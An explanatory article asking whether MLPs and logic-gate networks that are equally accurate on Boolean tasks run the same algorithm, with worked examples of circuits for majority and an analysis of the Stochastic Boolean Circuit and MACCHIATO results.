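# Whether equally accurate networks run the same algorithm: MLPs and logic-gate networks on Boolean tasks

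## Boolean functions, logic gates and multilayer perceptrons

A neural network is a mathematical function in which layers of simple units combine numerical inputs according to adjustable weights. Training tunes the weights until the outputs are correct. If two networks with different designs are trained on the same small logic problem, and both give the correct answer for every possible input, do they compute those answers in the same way?

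Logic problems suit this question because their possible inputs can all be listed. With three switches, for example, one can list every setting and record what each unit inside a network does on all of them. In *Certifiable Boolean Reasoning Is Universal*, Li, Kratsios and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary networks alongside one assembled from logic gates, and the ordinary networks got slightly more of the problems entirely right.

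### Truth tables

A Boolean function on B bits takes B inputs, each either 0 or 1, and returns a single 0 or 1. (Read 1 as "true" and 0 as "false".) Its truth table is the list of its outputs for all 2^B settings of the inputs. With three bits there are eight rows. Here is the table for majority, the function that returns 1 when at least two of its three inputs are 1:

| a | b | c | majority |
|---|---|---|---|
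| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each way of filling in the last column defines a different function. The column has 2^B entries, each of which can be 0 or 1, so there are 2^(2^B) Boolean functions on B bits. That makes 256 functions on three bits, 65,536 on four and more than four billion on five. Each extra bit doubles the length of the table and squares the number of functions.

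### Gates and Boolean circuits

For two bits, the same formula gives 2^4 = 16 functions, which are the two-input logic gates. They all fit in one table, where the column headings give the values of a and b, in that order.

| Gate | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FALSE | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a AND b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| a AND NOT b | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| a | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| NOT a AND b | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
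| b | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| a XOR b | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| a OR b | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a NOR b | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a XNOR b | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| NOT b | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| a OR NOT b | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| NOT a | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| NOT a OR b | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| a NAND b | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| TRUE | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

XOR, "exclusive or", is 1 when the inputs differ. NOR, NAND and XNOR are the negations of OR, AND and XOR. Six of the sixteen functions ignore one or both inputs: the two constants, the copies of a and b, and the negations of a and b. Keeping them in the list is convenient because NOT then counts as a two-input gate that ignores its second input.

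A Boolean circuit is a set of gates wired together without loops. Each gate takes its inputs from the original bits or from gates earlier in the wiring, and a final gate delivers the answer. Majority has an obvious circuit, which checks every pair of inputs:

(a AND b) OR (a AND c) OR (b AND c)

That is five two-input gates, three ANDs and two ORs. It also has a less obvious one:

(a AND b) OR (c AND (a XOR b))

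This version comes from hardware for adding binary numbers. When an adder sums three bits, it carries a 1 to the next column exactly when at least two of them are 1, so the carry is the majority of the three bits. Bates (2026), in *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks*, uses this form of the carry in networks whose weights a program sets directly, without training.

The second circuit, the adder's, uses four gates and computes different intermediate values. On the input 111, all three ANDs in the pair-checking circuit output 1. In the adder's circuit, the XOR outputs 0, so the branch through c also outputs 0 and the final 1 comes from a AND b alone. One wire in the adder's circuit always carries a XOR b, a value that no gate in the pair-checking circuit computes. Both circuits have the same truth table, so we cannot tell from the table which one produced it.

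A third circuit comes from a recipe that works for every Boolean function. For each row of the table whose output is 1, write an AND that is true on that row only, then join these ANDs with ORs. Majority has four such rows, so the recipe gives

(NOT a AND b AND c) OR (a AND NOT b AND c) OR (a AND b AND NOT c) OR (a AND b AND c)

which takes eleven two-input gates if negated inputs come free. Li and colleagues rely on this construction to show that some circuit exists for any function, at a price of up to B × 2^B appearances of input bits in the formula. So every function has at least one circuit. In fact it has infinitely many, if only because anyone can add a pair of NOTs that cancel.

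### Multilayer perceptrons

The ordinary networks in this story are multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs. The basic part is a unit, which multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results together with a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. The usual choice today is the rectified linear unit, ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero:

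ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

Units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) defines the output of layer i as h(i) = f(h(i−1)W(i) + b(i)), where W(i) holds the layer's weights, b(i) holds its biases, f is the nonlinearity and h(0) is the input. Units between the input and the output are hidden units, and a hidden unit's activation is the number it produces on a given input.

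For a yes-or-no task, the last layer has a single unit. During training, its sum z usually goes through the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number into the range between 0 and 1. A threshold at 0.5 turns the result into a bit, which is 1 at or above the threshold and 0 below it, so 0.51 and 0.99 both become 1. Since the sigmoid equals 0.5 exactly at z = 0, the bit is 0 when z is negative and 1 otherwise. Barceló and colleagues therefore drop the sigmoid for trained networks.

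Training starts from random weights. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct ones. Gradient descent uses calculus to find the direction in which a small change to each weight would reduce the loss, takes a small step in that direction, and repeats. Li and colleagues trained their MLPs on complete truth tables with RMSProp, a variant that scales the step separately for each weight. Their loss was binary cross-entropy. If p is the network's output on a row, the loss for that row is −log p where the correct answer is 1 and −log(1 − p) where it is 0. Hidden units affect the loss only through p, so any arrangement of them that yields the same outputs has the same loss, whether or not it resembles a set of logic gates.

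Still, a ReLU unit can be a logic gate. Give it two input bits, a weight of 1 on each and a bias of −1, and it computes ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1):

| x1 | x2 | x1 + x2 − 1 | after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last column is AND. The construction extends to n inputs with a bias of −(n − 1). Likewise, ReLU(1 − x) computes NOT, and ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) computes NOR.

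A single ReLU unit cannot compute OR or XOR exactly. Suppose ReLU(w1x1 + w2x2 + b) outputs 0 on 00 and 1 on both 01 and 10, as both gates require. Then b ≤ 0, w1 + b = 1 and w2 + b = 1. On 11 the unit outputs w1 + w2 + b = 2 − b, which is at least 2, but the correct output is 1 for OR and 0 for XOR. Thresholding the output at 0.5 would fix OR, because 2 − b is above 0.5, but not XOR. Bates therefore gets OR by negating NOR in a further layer, and XOR by taking the AND of NAND and OR.

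These pieces are enough to convert any Boolean circuit into an MLP, and Barceló and colleagues prove that the conversion is quick. They replace each gate with ReLU units, insert units that copy their input wherever a wire would skip a layer, and set the weight of every unused connection to zero. The pair-checking circuit and the adder's circuit for majority can therefore each be converted into an MLP that follows it gate by gate.

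### Function and algorithm

MLPs need not follow any such circuit, though, and two other networks for majority make the point with a single hidden layer each.

One way for a network to compute a Boolean function is as a lookup table. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a collection of hand-built network constructions, does this for any Boolean function in two layers, with one hidden unit for each possible input. The unit for 110, for instance, is ReLU(a + b − c − 1), which equals 1 on 110 and 0 on the seven other inputs. Three-input majority uses eight such units, and the output adds up the four for inputs where the majority is 1.

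The other network counts the inputs that equal 1, s = a + b + c. It has only two hidden units, ReLU(s − 1) and ReLU(s − 2), and outputs the first minus the second. When s is 0 or 1, both units and the output are 0. When s is 2 the units are 1 and 0, and when s is 3 they are 2 and 1, so the output is 1 in both cases.

Both networks compute majority correctly on all eight inputs, with outputs well away from the 0.5 threshold, but their hidden layers have little in common. In the lookup network, each input activates a different hidden unit, so the hidden layer identifies the input exactly. In the counting network, 110, 101 and 011 all produce the same pair of activations, so no later layer could recover which two bits were 1. One of the counting units also takes the value 2, so it is not binary.

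The two networks share a function, the pairing of inputs with outputs that the truth table captures completely. They differ in their algorithm, the procedure that gets from input to output. Yanofsky (2010), in *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm*, illustrates this old distinction with sorting. Quicksort and mergesort are different algorithms for the same function, putting a list in order, and a class of students asked to program mergesort will write many different programs for that one algorithm. A trained MLP with its particular weights is most like one of those programs. Doubling a hidden ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights produces a different list of weights, but hardly anyone would call it a different method. How much can change before the method is different is harder to say, and Yanofsky calls drawing that line "really a subjective decision".

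The algorithm a network runs can matter even when its answers are right. Barceló and colleagues open with an imaginary journal that lets a machine-learning system accept or reject papers. An author asks why a paper was rejected. Perhaps it would have been accepted with a better motivation and two fewer formulas. Perhaps the system rejects any paper over ten pages in a font below 11 points, whatever its content. Or perhaps it accepts only one in twenty of the papers that cite nothing from the journal. The verdict is the same in each case, but an editor who learned that the second or third explanation was true would presumably stop using the system.

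All three of these explanations are facts about the function, so someone with the system's complete truth table could work out each of them by looking up rows, without examining the system's internals. But the truth table for a system with a hundred yes-or-no inputs has about 10^30 rows, so testers can try only a tiny fraction of them and have to trust the system on the rest. That trust often rests on a belief about the system's method, namely that it got the tested cases right because it applies the correct rule, and so will get the others right too.

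The belief can fail, as the counting network shows. Suppose a tester tries every input except 111. On those seven rows s is at most 2, so the unit ReLU(s − 2) always outputs zero and its outgoing weight doesn't affect any answer. The network computes majority if that weight is −1, but if it is −2, the network computes "exactly two of the three" and returns 0 on 111. Both versions answer all seven tested rows correctly. Gradient descent on those rows would not correct the weight either, because the weight's gradient is proportional to the unit's output, which is always zero. A person who reads the weights, however, can tell the two networks apart without running the missing row.

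In *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization*, Ghoukasian and Kratsios (2026) study the case where only part of the truth table is available. They point to growing evidence that networks trained by gradient descent can fit their training data, or exploit statistical shortcuts in it, without recovering the underlying rule. They instead learn an explicit Boolean circuit from the data and then convert it into an MLP, so the algorithm is known from the start. Ordinary training leaves no such record, so interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of trained models, have to reconstruct the algorithm from weights and activations. Small Boolean tasks are useful for testing their tools because all 2^B rows of the truth table are available, so the function is fully known and only the algorithm has to be found.

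## A logic-gate network and the MLPs matched to it

In February 2026, Li and colleagues presented the Stochastic Boolean Circuit (SBC), a network that is trained by gradient descent and yields a Boolean circuit at the end. Gradient descent cannot train a Boolean circuit directly because no small change turns an AND gate into an OR gate.

### Training gates by gradient descent

Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, got around this by letting each unit compute a blend of all 16 gates during training and making it settle on one gate afterwards. To blend gates, they needed versions that accept any number between 0 and 1. They used these formulas, among others:

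- a AND b becomes ab
- a OR b becomes a + b − ab
- a XOR b becomes a + b − 2ab

Each formula gives the probability that the gate outputs 1 when its inputs are independently 1 with probabilities a and b. When a and b are each 0 or 1, the formula reproduces the gate's truth table.

Each unit also has 16 adjustable weights, one per gate. The softmax function turns them into positive proportions that add up to 1:

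p_i = e^(w_i) / (e^(w_1) + … + e^(w_16))

The unit's output is the average of the 16 gate formulas, weighted by these proportions. Raising one gate's weight slightly shifts the output towards that gate's formula, so gradient descent can adjust the weights. After training, each unit keeps only the gate with the largest proportion, a step called argmax, and the network becomes an ordinary Boolean circuit. Petersen and colleagues wanted speed, and their circuits classified over a million images of handwritten digits per second on one processor core, with more than 97.5% accuracy.

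In their networks the wires are random and fixed, so training chooses the gates but not which inputs each gate receives. Later work also used a softmax to choose the wires. In *A Method for Optimizing Connections in Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2025), each gate input has a weighted set of candidate wires, and the weights become more peaked during training until argmax can pick one. *LILogic Net* (2025) compares fixed random wires, a softmax over the whole previous layer, and a softmax over a few random candidates. Li and colleagues do not cite Petersen and colleagues, but the SBC clearly belongs to this family.

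### How the SBC works

For a task with three input bits, a, b and c, the SBC starts with a row of wires, each carrying one of these bits or its negation. A softmax over six weights gives the probability of each value, and the same bit can end up on several wires or on none. Li and colleagues call this step bit lifting.

Each unit in the next layer reads two wires. One softmax gives the probabilities for its first input, and another gives those for its second. A gate that reads the same wire twice is mostly wasted, so the formula for the second input multiplies each wire's score by one minus the probability that the first input uses that wire. If the first input uses a wire with probability 0.9, that wire's score for the second input is multiplied by 0.1. A third softmax, over 16 weights, gives the probability of each gate. Later layers choose wires and gates the same way until a single output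 is left.

Sampling all these choices with the probabilities that the weights assign gives one Boolean circuit. The weights therefore define a probability distribution over Boolean circuits, hence the name.

Li and colleagues prove that for every setting of the weights, a draw is a Boolean circuit with probability 1. They prove this by checking that every lifted wire carries an input bit or its negation, every unit reads two wires from the previous layer, and every gate is one of the 16. The theorem therefore holds both before and after training, even for a network that gets every row of the truth table wrong. Whether the circuit computes the correct function depends on training. The same argument applies to the networks of Petersen and colleagues once each unit has kept a single gate.

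Their universality theorem is about what an SBC can compute. For any Boolean function f on B bits and any failure probability δ > 0, there is an SBC with weights such that

P(the sampled circuit equals f on all 2^B inputs) ≥ 1 − δ

The proof arranges the row-by-row formula of ANDs and ORs as a binary tree, pads the short branches with gates that copy one input, and makes the weights of the desired choices large. If the desired gate has weight η and the other fifteen have weight 0, a draw picks a wrong gate with probability 15/(e^η + 15). This probability is 43% at η = 3 and 0.07% at η = 10, so with large enough weights all the choices are very likely to be correct at once.

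The tree can have up to 2B × 2^B leaves, which is 20,480 for ten bits. A companion theorem gives much smaller networks for functions that depend on a few of their inputs. If only about log B of the B bits matter, roughly B log B units are enough. Each lifted wire also has 2B weights, which this unit count does not include. These are existence results, so they do not guarantee that gradient descent will find the right weights.

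Li and colleagues train a soft network without random draws. Each wire carries a weighted average of its candidates, and each unit outputs a weighted average of gates. After training, they decode the network by taking the argmax of every choice. The same weights therefore describe a soft network, a distribution over sampled circuits and one decoded circuit. The soft network generally isn't Boolean, but the decoded circuit is, for the same reason that the sampled circuits are.

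### From soft network to hard gates

The soft network and its hardened version can disagree, even in a single unit. Rüttgers, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, describe a unit with proportion 0.4 on the gate that copies a, 0.3 on the gate that copies b and 0.3 on a OR b. Its outputs are as follows, with the hardened unit in the last column:

| a | b | soft output | soft output, thresholded at 0.5 | after argmax (copy a) |
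|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the task is OR. The soft unit gets every row right, but argmax picks a gate that fails on the input 01, and a random draw gives a correct gate 30% of the time. Rüttgers and colleagues avoid this particular failure by giving each unit four parameters, one per row of its truth table, and rounding each row separately.

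The accuracy lost in hardening varies with the task. On handwritten digits, Petersen and colleagues lost less than 0.1%, because most units had already settled on one gate. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, *Mind the Gap* (Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues, 2025) reports a loss of about 3%. Its training method reduces that loss by 98%. Each unit adds random noise to its weights and uses only the winning gate to compute its output, while the gradient still comes from the soft blend. The main networks in *On the Depth Scalability of Logic Gate Networks* (2026) make hard choices of both wires and gates in this way, but they need no later conversion because the network that produces the training outputs is already the Boolean circuit.

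*Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Gerlach, 2026) proves that hardening a soft network can make it wrong even when every unit is nearly certain of its gate. Suppose 100 units each put 99% on the constant FALSE and 1% on TRUE, and the output is their sum. The soft sum is 1, but after argmax every unit is FALSE and the sum is 0. If the right answer is 1, the soft network is correct and the hardened one is wrong. With 1,000 units that each put 0.1% on TRUE, every unit is more certain, but the two sums still differ by 1. The construction is artificial, but it shows that the certainty of individual units is not enough to prove that hardening is harmless.

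### The scores

Each task in Li and colleagues' experiment is a Boolean function that a program generated as a formula, typically an OR of ANDs. They trained each network on its task's complete truth table and scored it on the same table. Exact match (EM) is the share of tasks on which every row is right.

They compared the SBC with ReLU MLPs under three rules for choosing the MLP's size. The scores are averages over five random seeds, with standard deviations.

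| Network | How the size was set | Average parameters | EM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBC | estimate from the task's formula, plus extra width | not reported | 0.971 ± 0.003 |
| MLP, neuron match | same width and depth as the SBC | 368 | 0.987 ± 0.002 |
| MLP, soft parameter match | at most as many parameters as the SBC trains | 683 | 0.992 ± 0.001 |
| MLP, total parameter match | the same limit plus an allowance for the SBC's fixed gate formulas | 1,154 | 0.999 ± 0.002 |

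At these rates, the SBC would fail 29 of every thousand tasks, and the MLPs would fail 13, 8 and 1. The gap between the SBC and even the smallest MLPs is several times the variation between seeds.

The neuron match is the most informative comparison because its MLPs beat the SBC with little more than half as many parameters. The SBC must train at least 683 parameters, since the soft parameter match allows MLPs that average that many. It uses many parameters per unit, including 16 weights just to choose the gate. The 0.999 comes from a less equal comparison, the total parameter match, which lets the MLPs train more parameters than the SBC does.

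Li and colleagues call the SBC competitive, which seems fair for a gap of 1.6 to 2.8 percentage points. They argue for the SBC on the basis of the networks' internal structure, having found that few of the MLPs' hidden units are two-valued.

### How even was the match?

Li and colleagues tuned the SBC's settings in stages, ranking them by EM, but report no search over the MLPs' own settings. They first searched broadly over wire-selection methods, optimizers and other options, including whether to use bit lifting, and the best configuration scored 0.865. Next they compared formulas for the soft gates, and the best of these scored 0.872. Finally they varied the size. Extra depth tended to lower EM, but extra width raised it considerably, and they settled on ten more units per layer than their estimate from the formula. The reported 0.971 comes from that setting. Under the neuron match, the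 MLPs received the same extra width. Extra width does not always help networks in the SBC's family. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Kernel Redundancy for Scaling Logic Gate Networks*, found that wider image classifiers made of gates stopped improving as their groups of gates grew more alike.

The best configuration also omits bit lifting, and it starts learning its wires with a bias towards certain pairs of input bits. Before training on a task, a program uses the truth table to find these pairs, which are the ones with the highest mutual information with the output, meaning that knowing the pair removes the most uncertainty about the answer.

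This can be a large hint. Suppose the task has three input bits, a, b and c, and the answer is a XOR b. Knowing a and b determines the answer, while knowing a and c leaves both answers equally likely, so the calculation identifies the right wires. It doesn't help with majority, because all three pairs are equally informative. The best configuration that learned its wires without the hint scored 0.750, compared with 0.865 with the hint. Those runs apparently also used bit lifting, so the hint may not explain the whole difference.

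None of this gives the SBC information that the MLPs lacked, because the MLPs trained on the same complete truth tables. An MLP unit also has no wires to choose, since it reads every output of the previous layer. But the calculation and the tuning are still task-specific advantages for the SBC. The SBC did worse even with them, so the finding that ordinary MLPs do at least as well is fairly safe. The 0.971 does not show that an SBC trains this well without such help.

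The formula for the soft gates mattered even more than the wires. Li and colleagues tested three, keeping the other settings fixed:

| Formula between 0 and 1 | EM | Share of rows correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.872 | 0.991 |
| Smooth bump | 0.848 | 0.987 |
| Multilinear | 0.569 | 0.955 |

The multilinear formula, in which AND is a product, comes from Petersen and colleagues. All three match the truth tables exactly or very nearly when the inputs are 0 or 1, so the difference must come from their outputs for inputs between 0 and 1.

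A small calculation suggests why. If both inputs to an AND are 0.8, the product is 0.64, and a second AND that receives 0.64 on both inputs outputs 0.41. After two layers, a fairly confident 1 has fallen below the threshold. The Gaussian formula instead weights each corner of the truth table by how close the inputs are to it. With a bandwidth of 0.3, for example, the first AND gives 0.93 and the second 0.98, so the values move back towards 1. Li and colleagues don't offer an explanation, and this one may be incomplete. Changing the soft gates moved the SBC's score by 30 percentage points, more than ten times the largest gap between the SBC and the MLPs, so the ranking of the two architectures depends on details of the training recipe as well as on whether the network uses gates or ReLUs.

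### Soft network or decoded circuit

Li and colleagues leave unclear whether the soft SBC or the decoded circuit scored 0.971, and the difference matters a great deal. They write that they compute EM by thresholding the model's truth-table predictions at 0.5, which suggests the soft network, since a decoded circuit outputs only 0 and 1 and needs no threshold. They also monitored EM during training to decide when to stop, before the final decoding. Yet their summary of the experimental system lists "arg max decoding at evaluation", which suggests the decoded circuit. They do not report the two scores separately. In related work, Petersen and colleagues report only accuracies after hardening, and Yousefi and colleagues report accuracies both before and after.

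The universality theorem allows layers as wide as the function requires, but the network that Li and colleagues trained has only two wires leading from each layer to the next. Each layer has many units working in parallel. In the soft network, each wire carries a weighted average of all their outputs, and after decoding it carries the output of one unit. The first layer of the decoded circuit therefore passes on two bits, each computed by one gate from two inputs. Later layers receive no other information about the input, so the circuit's output can depend on at most four input bits, however deep the circuit is.

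The decoded circuit therefore cannot compute the majority of three bits. Call the two wires u and v. Together they must read all three bits, so we can name the bits so that u reads a and b, and v reads b and c. When b is 0, majority equals a AND c. Then u must vary with a and v with c, so all four combinations of u and v occur, and exactly one of them must give the output 1. When b is 1, majority equals a OR c. All four combinations occur again, but three of them must give 1. The later layers apply the same function to u and v in both cases, so the number of combinations that give 1 cannot change with b.

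The soft network, however, can compute majority. Three units in the first layer can copy a, b and c, and a wire can average them equally. The wire then carries the fraction of inputs that are 1, which is 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Later layers can copy this value to the output, where a threshold at 0.5 gives majority on all eight rows. This soft SBC computes majority by counting, much as the two-unit MLP did. Its score would be perfect, although decoding it gives a circuit that copies a single bit.

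Whether anything like this happened in the trained networks depends on the tasks, but Li and colleagues don't report how many tasks there were or how many input bits they had. The formulas were short, averaging 11.8 symbols (counting every operator and every appearance of a variable), and the program that generated them did not simplify them. Many may well have reduced to functions that a four-input circuit can compute, in which case a decoded score of 0.971 is possible. But if 0.971 is the soft networks' score, the experiment compared two kinds of real-valued network, and the theorem about sampled circuits does not apply to the kind that scored 0.971.

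## What an exact-match score establishes

Exact match counts the truth tables a network gets entirely right, while row accuracy is the share of rows it gets right. A task with six input bits has 64 rows, so a network that gets one row wrong has a row accuracy of 98.4% on that task but no exact match.

The difference between exact match and per-row accuracy matters most for lopsided functions. The AND of six bits is 1 on only one of its 64 rows, so a network that always outputs 0 gets 98.4% of the rows right without learning anything. Exact match also gets harder as tables grow. If each row independently had a 99% chance of being right, a network would get all of a 64-row table right 53% of the time, and all of a 1,024-row table right about once in 30,000 attempts.

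In practice, the errors cluster in a few tasks. The best soft-gate formula that Li and colleagues tested got 99.1% of rows right but only 87.2% of tasks, so all the wrong rows are in the other 12.8% of tasks. If the row figure is an average over tasks, those tasks had about 7% of their rows wrong on average, or four or five rows in a table of 64.

### The same function on every bit string

Two networks that both reach exact match on a task return the same bit for every bit string. Most machine-learning tests establish much less, because two models that agree on a sample of inputs may differ on the rest. The SBC reached exact match on 97.1% of tasks and the smallest MLPs on 98.7%, so they computed the same function on at least 95.8% of tasks, even if they never failed on the same task.

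This agreement holds after thresholding, and only for binary inputs. The counting network and the lookup network for majority agree on all eight rows of the truth table, but if all three inputs are ½, the counting network outputs ½ and the lookup network outputs 0. No Boolean task contains such an input, so exact match cannot detect the difference.

Li and colleagues call their benchmark "truth-table completion", but training includes every row of the table, so the scores don't measure generalisation. A network can get a perfect score by memorising the table, as the lookup network does.

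### Withholding rows

Suppose instead that training uses only T of the 2^B rows. The remaining rows could each be 0 or 1, so 2^(2^B − T) functions fit the data. With 12 bits and 1,000 training rows, that is about 10^932 functions. Each withheld row is 1 in half of these functions and 0 in the other half, so the data alone favour neither answer. The network's output on that row depends on its architecture, initial weights and training, so its answers on withheld rows are evidence about its method.

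If the task is two-bit XOR and training omits the row 11, the other three rows fit both XOR and OR. *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2023) studies which function training finds in cases like this. It describes the candidates as polynomials, writing each bit as +1 or −1. If +1 stands for 0 and −1 for 1, XOR is the product x1x2. Every Boolean function can be written in exactly one way as a weighted sum of products of inputs, and its degree is the number of inputs in the largest product.

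On the three training rows, x1x2 equals x1 + x2 − 1, which has degree 1 instead of 2. The two expressions differ on row 11, where x1 and x2 are both −1. The product is +1, which stands for 0, but x1 + x2 − 1 is −3, which is negative and so stands for 1. The lower-degree expression therefore completes the table as OR. *Making Transformers Logical* (2026) uses this task, among others, to test whether transformers fill in missing rows the same way.

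Abbe and colleagues define the min-degree interpolator as the polynomial that fits the training rows with the smallest sum of squared coefficients at the highest degree, with ties broken at the next degree down, and so on. For functions that depend on a few of many inputs, they prove that gradient descent finds it in three simplified kinds of model, such as a two-layer network without nonlinearities. In their experiments, transformers tended towards it too. *Learning to Reason with Neural Networks* (2022) had already linked this bias to the order of learning, since certain networks learn low-degree products first. Once those fit the training rows, there is no error left from which to learn higher-degree products.

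The theorems do not cover an ordinary ReLU MLP with all its layers trained. Abbe and colleagues also report that very large learning rates and some other architectures leave more weight on high-degree products.

One of their examples is majority, with training data in which a and b are never both 1. That withholds the rows 110 and 111. Majority is

(x1 + x2 + x3 − x1x2x3)/2

which has degree 3, but on the six training rows it equals

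(x1 + x2 + 2x3 − x1x3 − x2x3)/2

which has degree 2. The signs of the second expression give the function (a OR b) AND c. Here are its answers on the withheld rows, beside those of two other methods that are also perfect on the training rows:

| Method | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | 1 |
| Counting the 1s | 1 | not determined |
| Lookup table of the training rows | 0 | 0 |
| Min-degree interpolator | 0 | 1 |

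The counting network gets 110 right because 011 and 101 have the same count, but its answer on 111 is again undetermined. The lookup network has no unit for either withheld row, so it outputs 0 on both. A network's answers on these two rows could rule out some of the three methods but could not identify the one it uses, because the adder's circuit, the pair-checking circuit, and a counting network whose undetermined weight happens to be right all answer 1 on both rows.

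Research has found a related bias in transformers. A Boolean function is sensitive at a string if flipping some single bit of the string changes the output. XOR is sensitive at every string. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that, for long enough inputs, a transformer with random weights has zero probability of computing a function that is sensitive at every string.

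Such functions are not rare in themselves. In a random function, each string on B bits is an exception with probability 2^−B, so there is about one exception on average, and the probability of having none is about 37%. The bias must therefore come from the transformer. The result concerns networks before training, but the paper argues that training is very unlikely to generalise towards a function that so few weight settings encode. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) suggests a further obstacle, which is that functions of higher degree need larger weights and the loss should curve more sharply around them.

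### MACCHIATO: learning the Boolean circuit first

Ghoukasian and Kratsios's algorithm MACCHIATO learns a Boolean circuit from part of a truth table and then translates it into a ReLU MLP. It is named after Espresso, a standard method for simplifying logic formulas. Espresso takes a table in which each row is 1, 0 or "don't care" and returns an OR of ANDs that is correct on every specified row, using the don't-care rows to shorten the formula. For majority with 110 and 111 withheld, the shortest such formula is (a AND c) OR (b AND c), which wrongly gives 0 on 110. The min-degree interpolator gives the same function, so preferring low degree leads to the same mistake here as preferring short formulas.

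Running Espresso on all B bits requires a table with 2^B entries, so MACCHIATO gives it at most K bits at a time:

1. Start with the answer 0 everywhere, and mark the training rows where the current answer is wrong.
2. For each input bit, find the pairs of training rows that differ only in that bit, and compute how often exactly one row of the pair is marked. This estimates the bit's influence on the errors.
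3. Take the K most influential bits and group the training rows by their values on those bits. A group becomes 1 if most of its rows are marked, 0 if most are unmarked, and "don't care" if it is tied or empty.
4. Run Espresso on this small table, and flip the current answer wherever the resulting formula is 1.
5. Repeat for up to 20 rounds, stopping early if no training row is wrong or no bit has any influence on the errors.

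Flipping an answer is an XOR, so the final circuit is an XOR of the formulas from the separate rounds.

If K is too small, the algorithm can fail even with a complete table. One example is the majority of three bits, a, b and c, with all eight rows and K = 2. The bits are equally influential, and the algorithm breaks the tie by choosing a and b. These determine the output when they agree, but when they differ the output depends on c, so each of those two groups is tied, with one row for each output. Espresso can then return the formula "a", which is wrong on 011 and 100. In the next round, each wrong row shares its group with a correct row, so the groups tie again and the algorithm finds nothing to correct, leaving six of the eight rows right. With K = 3, it would get all eight right in the first round.

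### Compiling the circuit into an MLP

The compiled MLP has five layers after the input. The first holds every input bit and its negation. The next two compute the ANDs and ORs, using two ReLU units for each gate. If r inputs add up to s, then

AND = ReLU(s − r + 1) − ReLU(s − r)

OR = ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1)

The weights of the following layer carry out the subtractions. The last two layers compute the XOR of the rounds. With three rounds, of which s output 1, the formula is

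XOR = ReLU(s) − 2 ReLU(s − 1) + 2 ReLU(s − 2)

which gives 0, 1, 0 and 1 as s goes from 0 to 3.

Ghoukasian and Kratsios prove that the MLP agrees with the Boolean circuit on every bit string. Their certificate consists of the bits chosen in each round, the formulas, and a record of which units compute which gate. It applies to groups of units because a single unit may not behave like a gate. For example, in an OR of three inputs, the unit ReLU(s) can output 0, 1, 2 or 3.

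The certificate establishes which function the MLP computes, but that function may be the wrong one. A separate theorem bounds the error on the full table under certain conditions, including that each bit's influence is estimated reliably and that the corrections depend on only a few bits.

### The comparison with trained MLPs

Ghoukasian and Kratsios generated functions that depend on only some of the input bits, choosing those bits at random and filling in the truth table on them by coin flips. They compared each compiled MLP with an ordinary one of the same depth and hidden widths, trained with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent. The scores below are average row accuracies over 20 runs. With 12 or 15 bits, the test covers the whole table, including the training rows.

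| Setting | Input bits | Bits that matter | Training rows | K | Espresso on all bits | MACCHIATO | Trained ReLU MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 8 | 1,000 | 6 | 0.965 | 0.842 | 0.917 |
| 2 | 12 | 6 | 1,000 | 4 | 1.000 | 0.848 | 1.000 |
| 3 | 15 | 8 | 4,000 | 6 | 1.000 | 0.838 | 1.000 |
| 4 | 20 | 8 | 4,000 | 6 | 1.000 | 0.763 | 0.998 |
| 5 | 23 | 8 | 4,000 | 6 | 1.000 | 0.607 | 0.932 |
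| 6 | 12 | 8 | 500 | 6 | 0.778 | 0.798 | 0.721 |
| 7 | 15 | 8 | 500 | 6 | 0.651 | 0.691 | 0.625 |
| 8 | 15 | 8 | 1,000 | 8 | 0.839 | 0.993 | 0.727 |
| 9 | 20 | 15 | 32,768 | 10 | 0.571 | 0.606 | 0.577 |
| 10 | 20 | 8 | all 1,048,576 | 6 | over 3 hours | 0.918 | 1.000 |
| 11 | 21 | 10 | all 2,097,152 | 8 | over 3 hours | 0.904 | 1.000 |

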